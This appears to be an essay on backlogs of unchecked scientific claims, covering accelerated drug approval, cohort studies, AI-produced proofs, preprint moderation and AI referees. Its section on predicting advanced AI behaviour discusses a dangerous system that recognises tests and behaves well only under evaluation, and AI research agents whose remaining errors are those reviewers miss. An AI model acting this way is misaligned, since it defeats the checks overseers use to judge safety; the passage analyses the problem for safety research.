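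Since 1992 the FDA has used surrogates for accelerated approval. A company may sell a drug for a serious disease if a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, on condition that the company runs a confirmatory trial. The Pharma Digest's *Daily digest* (2026) for 5 December reports a new example, Velexbru, for a lymphoma of the central nervous system. In effect, the FDA accepts a quick check with a lower κ and relies on a slower check to compensate.

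Confirmatory trials for drugs given accelerated approval often run late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted since the procedure began still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of these, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, in a few cases by more than five years. Approval makes such trials harder to finish, because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to risk being given a placebo.

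When the results do come, they are often disappointing. In a 2024 *JAMA* paper, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 cancer drug uses that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43%. The FDA or the companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 still had no decision after a median of 6.3 years. The FDA had converted the remaining 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without evidence that patients lived longer or better.

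For someone with an untreatable cancer, a 43% chance of a real benefit now may be worth far more than certainty in six years. The trade-off is much worse when the drug is for healthy people or when a good treatment already exists. Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. A law passed in late 2022 lets the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

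## Claims that no affordable test can settle

A drug company can usually describe the Phase 3 trial that would settle whether its drug works, even if that trial takes years. For other important claims, the decisive test would cost too much, harm the people in it, or finish only after a decision is due. People still have to choose what to eat, governments have to set policies, and companies have to decide whether to release AI systems, so they rely on evidence that leaves far more doubt than a Phase 3 trial would.

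### Diet and long-term exposure

To find out whether eating nuts from the age of 30 prevents heart attacks at 70, researchers would have to keep thousands of people on two different diets for 40 years. No ethics committee would let them test a harmful exposure such as lead on randomly chosen children. Most of the evidence on such questions therefore comes from cohort studies, in which researchers record what people eat or are exposed to, follow them for years and compare how many in each group fall ill.

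Cohort studies can mislead because people who choose a food also differ in other ways from people who don't. In the 1980s, such studies linked diets rich in beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, with less lung cancer. A trial in Finland then gave beta-carotene pills to half of 29,133 male smokers. After five to eight years, the men who took them had 18% more lung cancer than the others. An American trial that combined beta-carotene with vitamin A ended early after showing an even larger increase.

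Most comparisons are less dramatic. In *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025) matched trials with cohort studies of nearly the same question, though the trial did not always come later. For 54 pairs they could compare risk ratios, where 0.8 means a 20% lower risk. On average, the trial's risk ratio divided by the cohort study's was 1.00, which is perfect agreement. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In a new comparison, Stadelmaier and colleagues would expect this ratio to fall between 0.64 and 1.56. A 20% lower risk in a cohort study could therefore correspond to anything from a 49% reduction to a 25% increase in the matching trial.

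The trial and the cohort study found effects in the same direction in 32 of the 54 pairs. Chance alone would produce about the same number, since 38 of the trials and 40 of the cohort studies found a lower risk. Many of the true effects are probably so close to zero that the direction of an estimate is mostly noise, and the two estimates clearly conflicted in only nine pairs. Cohort studies of diet may therefore be good at ruling out very large effects but poor at confirming small ones.

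The comparison also covers only questions that had been tested in a trial. Of the full set of 64 pairs, 40 concerned nutrients such as folic acid and only six concerned foods. Half of the trials lasted about four years or less, and none longer than about 11, so they provide little evidence about the effects of eating something for most of a lifetime.

### Why more records do not help

Cohort studies already have far more participants than trials. Stadelmaier, Beyerbach and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating agreement between evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, pooled all the studies of each kind on a given question. The pooled trials had a median of 4,862 participants, and the pooled cohort studies had a median of 119,269. Yet only 15 of 79 pairs of pooled results agreed under a strict rule, which required both results to show a significant effect in the same direction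 or both to show convincingly that any effect was small.

An invented example shows why a large sample is not enough. Suppose a supplement does nothing, but health-conscious people tend to take it. Among people who take it, 10% smoke, compared with 30% of those who don't. Over ten years a disease strikes 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. It will strike 2.8% of the people who take the supplement and 4.4% of the rest, a risk ratio of 0.64. With 10,000 people, half of them taking the supplement, the margin of error runs from about 0.52 to 0.78. With a million people it narrows to between 0.62 and 0.65. The true ratio is 1, so the larger study's estimate is more precise but no closer to the truth.

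If the researchers recorded who smoked, they could correct the error by calculating the risk within each group and weighting it by the group's share of the population:

risk if everyone took it = (0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 3.6%

The risk if nobody took the supplement is also 3.6%, so the apparent benefit disappears. But this adjustment works only if smoking is the only relevant difference between the two groups. If people who take the supplement also exercise more and nobody recorded exercise, another million records of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Random assignment would have balanced exercise too, even if nobody recorded it.

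The lowest rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation" covers only correlations, and Tomašev and colleagues place observational records there. Predicting the effect of an intervention is one rung higher and requires either an experiment or assumptions that cannot come from the records.

Sometimes the assumptions behind a causal claim are easy to accept. No trial assigned people to smoke for decades, but smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if some other trait explained all of this difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. No one could find such a trait. Most claimed effects of diet are much smaller, and ordinary differences between people could produce them.

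### Policies with one history

Governments can randomise some policies. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to allocate places in a public health insurance programme, which gave economists something close to a trial. But a national interest rate or trade agreement applies to everyone at once, so economists can only compare the country with its own past or with other countries.

Researchers studying a national reform seldom have many similar countries to compare. Suppose three of six similar countries adopt a reform, and all three then grow faster than the others. There are 20 ways to choose three countries out of six, so even if the reform had no effect and was adopted at random, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the three adopters grew fastest. Surveying another million people in each country would measure growth more precisely, but there would still be only six countries. Governments also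 don't adopt reforms at random, and may adopt one because growth is already picking up.

Even with plentiful data, the answer depends on who does the analysis. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025), 146 teams used the same census survey to estimate how much DACA, an American policy, changed the share of eligible people working full-time. DACA, introduced in 2012, let some immigrants who had arrived illegally as children work legally. The median estimate was a rise of 3 percentage points, and the middle half lay between 1.4 and 5.1. The full range ran from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 66.

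The median standard error was only 0.7 points, which suggests a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. A policymaker who read only one of these analyses could not have told from it how much the others differed.

In a second round, the organisers specified which groups to compare. The middle half of the answers then spanned 4.3 points, up from 3.7, largely because some teams did not follow the instructions. In a third round, the organisers also supplied cleaned data, and the span narrowed to 2.7 points. By then the median answer had risen to 5 points, and the data could not show whether the answer the teams had moved towards under standard methods was better than the earlier one.

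*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 100 published studies, each reanalysed by at least five researchers. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same result as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 2% found the opposite effect, and most of the rest found no effect or were inconclusive.

The reasons analysts disagree are also hard to establish. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reported that researchers' views on immigration influenced their estimates of how it affects support for social programmes. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) traced this result to a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams. After they corrected the error, the effect of ideology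 was no longer statistically significant.

AI has made this kind of check much cheaper. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents the same stock market data and found that their answers differed because of the same sorts of choices that lead people to disagree, though over a narrower range. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports made their answers converge, mostly because the agents imitated the reports. Gao and Xiao then had agents list the defensible ways to analyse each of ten published studies and run them all, for tens of dollars per paper. Depending on the study, between 0% and 78% of the analyses supported the main conclusion with a statistically significant result.

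A low share of analyses supporting a conclusion is good evidence that the conclusion is fragile. A high share is weaker evidence that it is true, because every analysis uses the same data and may share the same flaw. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which applies a similar method to finance papers, adds that the models may have been trained on the papers and on published criticisms of them. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) points out that someone who can easily generate many defensible analyses can also misuse them by publishing only the convenient ones.

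### Expensive checks and missing checks

The 40-year diet trial is an expensive check. Researchers know how to run it and would get an answer if they had enough money, time and willing volunteers. A comparison with a second United States that never introduced DACA is a missing check, because no amount of money could make it possible.

A check can also come too late. Anyone will be able to check a forecast for 2040 in 2040, but that will not help a government deciding today. Other checks are possible but unacceptable because they would cause the harm being studied, as a trial of lead exposure would.

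Money, automation and better methods can reduce a backlog of expensive checks. When no decisive check is available, they can only improve the substitutes. Cheap repeats don't help if they all share the same flaw.

### Predicting how advanced AI will behave

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its most important claims are about systems more capable than any that exist, for instance that such a system would not turn against its operators if it had the power to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely give an advanced AI that power and watch what it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal activity. They then have to judge what the results imply about a situation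 that none of the proxies reproduces.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. In medicine, testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but indirect, while testing it in patients is direct but may kill them. Clinical trial phases let drug developers move between the two in steps. Developers who want more productive AI can try a system and see whether benchmark scores or profits rise. But according to the note, there may be no test for alignment that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

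Combining the results of many indirect tests is hard because their errors may be correlated. Suppose a company has ten tests, each of which misses a dangerous system 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all ten tests will miss only about one dangerous system in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that a dangerous system can recognise tests and behave well in all of them, its chance of passing all ten is at least 5%, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would not lower that minimum. Bowkis and colleagues argue that misjudging such correlations could make a safety assessment badly wrong even if every individual result in it is right.

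Errors will probably become harder to spot as AI agents do more of the research. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Later experiments eventually expose such mistakes in most sciences, but the event that exposes a mistake in alignment research could be the catastrophe the research was supposed to prevent.

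Some alignment research is harder to check than the rest. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they judge results by a clear metric, such as how often a model cheats on a task. In "normal science", they test hypotheses against experiments or check the mathematics. One example is a study which found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting, they can only think and argue, because no experiment or proof will settle the matter before they need an answer. Carlsmith puts some alignment work in this third group, including descriptions of how AI might become dangerous and overall arguments that a system is safe. He thinks humanity has a weak record of judging conceptual research.

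In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that judging academic research, including alignment research, is easier than producing it. This is plausible for finding faults, since a reviewer can often confirm a flaw quickly once someone has pointed it out. It is less convincing for establishing that no serious flaw remains, as a safety assessment must.

A stronger case for optimism is that most of the work needed first may be on problems with measurable results. Carlsmith suggests that people could rely mainly on the kinds of experiments they already run to build an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. These experiments have advantages over those in biology, because researchers can inspect a model's internals and run tests at computer speed. Researchers can also study how to supervise work that they cannot judge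 directly. For example, they could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach those results. Success would be evidence that the same method of supervision works on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Carlsmith still expects conceptual work to be necessary for superintelligence, and accepts that even the first safety assessment would involve some, because someone has to combine the experimental results into an estimate of risk. The dispute is mostly about how far results from measurable problems and weaker systems carry over to systems that could cause a catastrophe. Researchers can gather some evidence on this by predicting how the next model will behave, then checking once it exists. A long run of correct predictions would be reassuring, but it would come entirely from systems that could not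 yet cause a catastrophe.

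## How results are used before they are checked

A wrong claim in a backlog does harm only when someone relies on it, as a doctor does by prescribing an untested treatment, or a mathematician by citing a lemma that nobody has read. A rough estimate of the harm multiplies four quantities:

harm = claims waiting × chance of error × uses per claim × cost of each use of a wrong claim

The invented branch of mathematics added 96,000 unchecked proofs in a year. Suppose 2% of them are wrong, later papers use each proof once on average, and each use of a wrong proof wastes $2,000 of a mathematician's time. The harm would be about $3.8 million. The invented branch of medicine added only 950 untested treatments, but about nine in ten would probably fail a trial. If 1,000 patients took each treatment, and each use of a failed one did $1,000 of harm, the harm would total $855 million. If a regulator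 kept the treatments off the market, hardly anyone would use them outside trials, and the harm would be close to zero.

The formula leaves out the benefit patients lose when the 95 treatments that work are delayed along with the rest. It also multiplies averages, so it understates the harm if people use wrong claims more often than right ones.

### Posting a paper

In physics, mathematics and computer science, most results first come into use through arXiv, a server for preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is scholarly and on topic, but they do not referee it. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then two years to double again.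 The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three active at a time. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, better papers can wait days or weeks before anyone outside arXiv can read them.

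Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, since the total might have been higher without it. But the cap leaves plenty of room for growth, because about 21,000 people submitting two papers each could produce October's total. telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors in large collaborations can take turns submitting.

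Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month, and that even rejected submissions count towards the limit. In the backlog model, arXiv has lowered the claim rate R instead of raising the capacity B. The limit is a real drawback for someone who finishes three good papers in a month, though a co-author can often submit the third. Without the limit, the queue would also have delayed good papers, including those of people who submit one a year.

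arXiv has also made carelessness riskier. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors face a year's suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. This should deter people who do not read their own manuscripts. It will not stop a well-presented paper with a wrong conclusion.

### What referees check

Journal referees examine papers more closely than arXiv's moderators do, but they seldom repeat the work. In a 2018 survey by Publons, a company that tracked peer review, referees spent a median of five hours on each report. They are usually unpaid and have no access to the original cells, mice or patients. Repeating one experiment cost the cancer biology project about $53,000. Referees therefore take the data largely on trust and judge whether the methods look sound and the conclusions follow. For most experimental papers, peer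 review is a proxy for checking the result. It comes closer to a real check in mathematics, where the whole argument is on the page.

Referees also miss many errors they could find by reading. In a 2008 experiment, Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each paper they sent to 607 referees of the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The referees found about three per paper on average, and training made little difference.

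Invented references are even easier to find, because looking one up takes about a minute. ChatAI reports a study in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023 and one in 277 did in the first weeks of 2026. The rate is still under 0.4%, but the tenfold rise suggests that many authors and journals skip even this check.

Referees and editors have long taken good writing as a hint of careful work. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that in AI-assisted manuscripts it now suggests the opposite. The study covered about two million preprints from 2018 to 2024 and used the text of abstracts to estimate when each researcher began writing with a language model. Researchers who did so went on to post about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on biology and social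 science servers.

The study cannot fully separate the effect of AI from the habits of the people who adopt it, since researchers with many papers to write have the most reason to use a language model. It also measures merit by journal publication, which depends on referees' opinions. It shows that polished prose has become a poor guide to what referees will accept, but it does not show that AI-assisted papers are more often wrong. Even so, referees have more papers to judge and one fewer way to judge them quickly. Both changes lower the correlation between recognition and truth in the formula of You and colleagues.

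### Results that depend on other results

Once a paper is available, other researchers can build on it. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten earlier results, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If ten results each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right depends on how their errors are related. It is about 60% if the errors are independent. It would approach 95% if the errors all tended to occur together, perhaps because every result relied on the same software, and it would be 50% if no two errors ever occurred together. For ten independent results to have a 95% chance of all being right, each would need a 99.5% chance.

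Cory-Wright warns in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that minor errors can compound in this way and waste years of work. Later work sometimes exposes the error, as when a laboratory builds on a false finding and its experiment fails. But the laboratory may blame its technique, and a team that gives up rarely publishes the reason. A conclusion can also be true even if one of the results behind it is false, so the 60% is the chance that the argument is sound, and the chance that its conclusion is true may be higher.

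### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

One manuscript in the October 2026 release of OpenAI's mathematics relies on two other new results from the same release. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians completed a proof in 1970 that no such procedure exists, but the same question about solutions in fractions remained open. The 62-page manuscript proves that no procedure exists for fractions either, provided that the two other results are correct.

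Both concern the arithmetic of elliptic curves (curves with cubic equations like the one above) or of related objects. The proof needs certain elliptic curves to have points with fractional coordinates, and it uses one of the results, a "2-converse" theorem, to show that they do. It uses the other, on a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, to limit how large the numerators and denominators of certain fractions can be. If the main argument and each of these two results independently had a 95% chance of being right, the whole proof would have had an 86% chance.

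Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of 38 of the release's problems, found no Lean version of the main proof and listed both supporting results as unverified. Other mathematicians did not wait for verification. Later in October, Sun (2026), in *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, studied the case of equations with a limited number of unknowns. Two papers from November, *Z is diophantine over Q with 26 unknowns* (2026) and *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026), open by describing OpenAI's theorem as proved. But on 19 November, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet verified OpenAI's solution.

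In *Why should Z be Diophantine in Q?*, Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026) were more cautious. They replaced the 2-converse with a standard conjecture about elliptic curves, and the bound on fractions with the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of numbers that satisfy a + b = c. They also assumed a conjecture about prime numbers to keep the argument short. Their theorem is conditional on all three conjectures, but the title page lists them, so readers can see that it is not a finished solution.

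Two AI-generated proofs had appeared on 5 November for a stronger statement, that polynomial equations over the fractions can single out the whole numbers. Kozachinskiy and colleagues explain that one proof assumes three OpenAI papers are correct, while the other is self-contained. Several researchers were still checking the self-contained proof two weeks later.

Bhargava and Burungale (2026) have now settled the problem with a further proof of the stronger statement, in *A Diophantine definition of Z in Q*. Their proof avoids both of OpenAI's supporting results. It gets the points it needs from a criterion that Tian, Yuan and Zhang published in 2017, and the bound from a theorem that von Känel and Kret published in 2023. It still uses an idea from OpenAI's proof and some constructions from Sun's paper. Pasten and Vidaux consider this proof safe to rely on and use it in their own theorem.

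The answer to the problem is therefore secure, although OpenAI's own proof was still unverified in mid-November. A later paper that uses only the theorem can now cite Bhargava and Burungale, but the new proof does not test OpenAI's 2-converse or its Fontaine–Mazur result, so it adds no support for a paper that uses either one.

This was also an unusually favourable case. The problem is so famous that leading number theorists dropped other work, and they found a way around the unverified parts within about six weeks. Few of the other manuscripts will get that much attention, but people have begun to use some of them. Xie derived a new theorem from a lemma about logical circuits in another manuscript, while stating that the survey did not verify the proofs it describes. Four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function, as Leech and colleagues note, but that result has a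 Lean proof.

### Citations after a failed replication

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Serra-Garcia and Gneezy examined papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals. Papers that failed to replicate had about 153 more citations on average than those that replicated. The gap did not shrink after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to these papers mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, and that interesting results attract citations.

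The sample was small, and the gap was widest among papers from *Nature* and *Science*, so the figure of 153 may not apply elsewhere. The finding that failed replications had little effect on citations is better supported. In a 2022 study of 98 psychology papers, von Hippel estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer than 3% of articles that cited an original study also cited the replication attempt.

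Authors often cite papers in passing, so a citation doesn't always mean that they relied on the result. But if people do rely more on wrong findings than on right ones, the harm formula needs a correction. Suppose 40% of findings are wrong, and people use each wrong finding 20 times and each right one 10 times. There are then 8 uses of wrong findings for every finding published (40% of 20), but multiplying the error rate by the average of 14 uses gives only 5.6.

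A flawed result can spread through meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, as well as through citations. In November 2020 researchers in Egypt posted a preprint reporting that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, cut deaths from COVID-19 by about 90%. Two widely read meta-analyses included it and concluded that ivermectin reduced deaths by more than half. In July 2021 Jack Lawrence, a student in London, reported that the preprint contained copied text and apparently duplicated patient records, and the preprint server withdrew it. When the team behind one of the meta-analyses left out the trials with serious problems, the benefit disappeared. Large trials later found no worthwhile benefit either.

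American pharmacies filled more than 88,000 ivermectin prescriptions in one week of August 2021, a month after the preprint was withdrawn, compared with about 3,600 a week before the pandemic. Rising infections and promotion of the drug by prominent people also contributed. But many doctors and patients had formed their view of the drug by then, and the withdrawal did not change it.

### Verification debt

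*Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary from November 2026, uses the term "verification debt" for what builds up in such cases, which is the checking that someone still has to do before anyone can rely on a claim. Like a financial debt, it can grow over time, because each new result that depends on the claim increases the harm an error would do and makes the original evidence harder to reconstruct.

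Suppose two new papers build on a claim in its first year, and two more build on each new paper the year after it appears. After three years, 14 papers depend on the claim. If the claim and each of these papers take two days to re-examine, dealing with an error now takes 30 days, when it would have taken two at the start. The comparison with a loan is limited because a borrower knows how much is owed, while nobody knows how much work an unchecked claim will need. The amount also depends on who does the work. According to the commentary, an expert may assess in minutes a claim that takes a novice days.

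The commentary proposes that research teams keep a map linking each of their claims to the sources, assumptions and tests behind it. If a test contradicts a claim, everything that depends on it goes back for review. Before an important decision, a named person must either have the remaining checks done or openly accept the risk of going ahead without them. The map also records which claims came from an AI system, but keeps a claim's origin separate from the evidence for it.

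Mathematicians already record some of what their results depend on when they state a theorem as conditional on a conjecture, as Kozachinskiy and colleagues did. *A rank-zero 2-converse to the Gross–Zagier and Kolyvagin theorem for elliptic curves* (2026) cites the exact edition of OpenAI's preprint, so readers can tell whether a later correction to the preprint affects the paper. On the day the server withdrew the ivermectin preprint, a similar record would have linked it to both meta-analyses that had used it.

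The proposal is untested, and keeping the map accurate takes work. AI agents could draft it, but under the proposal, human experts would correct the links and decide which claims count as verified. These experts are often already short of time. The extra work may be worthwhile for a drug programme, but it probably isn't for a paper that nobody will build on.

### Fields with a gate and fields without one

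Under verification debt, researchers decide when a claim is ready for use. Some fields take that decision away from them with gates, which are rules or institutions that forbid people to use a result until it has passed a stated check.

| Use | Check required beforehand | What happens to an unchecked claim |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a new drug | Clinical trials and FDA review | Patients wait |
| Flying with new aircraft software | Tests and reviews that satisfy the aviation regulator | Airlines wait |
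| Prescribing an approved drug for another disease | None for the new use | Doctors may act on it |
| Selling a dietary supplement | No proof that it works | Customers may buy it |
| Advising a government | Usually none | Ministers may act on it |

Aircraft software has to pass one of the strictest sets of checks for any kind of program before it can be used. The usual standard, DO-178C, bases its requirements on how much damage a failure could do. If a failure could cause a crash, the developer has to meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author has to confirm the work for 30 of them. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself.

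A check made before a result is used stops only the errors it can find. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software pushed their noses down in response to faulty readings from a single sensor. The software met its specification, but the safety analysis behind the specification wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a fault.

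When products don't need approval before sale, the check often comes after people have been hurt. Under a 1994 American law, a company can sell a supplement without showing that it works, and the FDA must show that a product is unsafe before removing it from sale. The agency proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant used for weight loss, in 1997, but did not ban it until 2004. By then it had reports linking ephedra to about 155 deaths. If AI systems proposed ten times as many supplements, no backlog of checks would delay their sale.

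Regulators approve a medicine for a particular use, but doctors may then prescribe it for others, which is called off-label prescribing. Most people who got ivermectin from pharmacies for COVID-19 obtained it this way. Radley and colleagues (2006) examined 160 common drugs and estimated that 21% of their American prescriptions in 2001 were off-label, and that 73% of those off-label prescriptions had little or no scientific support. AI searches for new uses of old drugs, such as those for liver fibrosis and leukaemia, therefore produce claims that a doctor can legally act on the next day.

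Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and found that off-label uses backed by strong evidence caused side effects at about the same rate as approved uses. For off-label uses without strong evidence, the rate was 54% higher than for approved uses. The patients were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But the result suggests that the evidence protects patients more than the formal approval does, and that requiring approval is useful mainly because it forces someone to collect the evidence.

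Policymakers can use a result before anyone has checked it, even when the check would be quick. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had average growth of −0.1% a year. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the finding to support spending cuts. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. With two colleagues, he recalculated the average as 2.2%.

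The formula error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from Reinhart and Rogoff's choices about which years to include and how to weight the countries, which economists can dispute. Governments might also have cut spending without the paper. But ministers had been citing the figure for three years before anyone outside the original team reran the calculation.

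When a gate requires results to be checked before use, a backlog therefore delays their use, whereas without a gate people rely on unchecked claims. Which is worse depends on how many of the claims are right. If one untested treatment in ten works, giving patients all of them does more good than harm only if the average benefit of a working treatment is more than nine times the average harm of a failed one. As with accelerated approval, whether those odds are acceptable depends on how ill the patients are and what other treatments they have. If AI produced so many weak candidates that only one in twenty worked, the benefit would have to be more than 19 times the harm, but patients waiting for the treatments that do work would still have a strong reason to want access before testing.

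## Adding checking capacity and choosing what to check

A field can shrink its backlog of unchecked results by doing more checks or by choosing better which ones to do. Automated laboratories and AI referees add checks. Filters, rankings and markets help researchers choose what to check, and choosing well matters most where each check takes years.

### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, computer-controlled robots measure out liquids or powders, move samples between instruments and record the results. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for such a laboratory, run by Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. The aim was to find a cheaper recipe for making protein without living cells. Each recipe mixes an extract of burst bacteria with DNA, salts, sugars and other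 ingredients. The test protein glows, so an instrument can measure how much of it each mixture has made.

GPT-5 proposed recipes in six rounds and received the measurements after each one. In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes, or about 200 a day. The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. These prices exclude the cost of the experiments.

Each mixture normally stood for 20 hours. Running 36,000 mixtures one after another would have taken 82 years, so the speed came from running hundreds at once. The six rounds, run in sequence, needed only five days of standing time. Machine time and human work took up much of the remaining time. People wrote the robots' protocols and prepared and loaded the ingredients. When early results differed by more than 40% between supposedly identical samples, they changed several stock solutions, which reduced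 the typical variation to 17%.

GPT-5's share of the improvement is hard to determine. Results jumped in the fourth round, when the model gained internet access and a copy of the paper behind the previous record, and when Ginkgo's staff had also switched to better DNA and a better bacterial extract. The robots' measurement was also a proxy for the final comparison, in which people tested the recipes by hand in larger tubes. Of the six best recipes, the one that ranked first in the tubes ranked last in the robots' smallest wells.

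Even so, this job was close to ideal for robots because it used small volumes of liquid, produced a result within a day and had a single number to improve. The A-Lab's robots had a harder job because experts still had to work out what each sample was.

Governments have begun to pay for more of these laboratories. NSF, which funds much of America's basic research outside medicine, has awarded $380 million over four years to 20 teams in biology, chemistry, materials and electronics. Other researchers will be able to run experiments remotely in the teams' laboratories. The Astera Institute, a charity, is adding about $20 million, partly to get the data published quickly. At the cancer biology project's $53,000 per experiment, NSF's money would pay for about 1,800 replications a year. That is far more than the 50 the project completed, but still a small number compared with the claims biologists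 publish.

British plans are at an earlier stage. Google DeepMind points to the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory, which already exists. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* provides up to £137 million, but for AI across all of science. In *Sovereign AI open call autonomous labs preliminary market engagement* (2025), the government's Sovereign AI Unit invited teams that build automated laboratories to come forward, so it could work out what support to offer.

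Automated laboratories help most where a test takes hours or days and most of the wait is for equipment. They can't shorten a growing season. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a crop bred to resist drought, which researchers have to grow for one or more seasons in several climates. Automated laboratories can also supply better candidates for clinical trials, but only simpler trials like RECOVERY would get answers from patients sooner.

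### AI referees

An AI model can check a manuscript without a laboratory. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger and colleagues at MathArena tested this on a large scale by having OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol pick out the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for counterexamples (Gehrunger, *AI reviews are the new normal*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The procedure then verified each counterexample and graded its severity.

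| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, though the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

A counterexample is strong evidence of an error, because other mathematicians can check it. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that a paper is sound, since the proof may be faulty even if the theorem is true, or the model may have missed a counterexample. The real share of papers from the earlier period with major errors is therefore probably above 6%.

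The later figure of 1.5% comes from just two papers, and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. Gehrunger thinks many authors now run such a check themselves and fix the errors it finds before posting. But more of the recent papers are partly AI-written, and Gehrunger says a model may find it harder to spot errors in an AI-generated argument. So recent papers may be more reliable than older ones, or the check may be missing more of their errors.

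Earlier tests of AI referees gave much worse results. *The Verification Bottleneck: Managing Trust in Post-AGI Science*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, puts AI's recall, the share of real errors it finds, at only 21%. This matches a May 2025 test in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, for which Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91, so a reader would have had to check about 16 reported errors to find one acknowledged error.

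Newer systems do better on part of the same collection. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, describe a system that divides a paper into segments, spends more computing on the difficult ones, and uses web searches to remove criticisms that cite nonexistent papers or theorems. It found 26 of 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 when given a single request.

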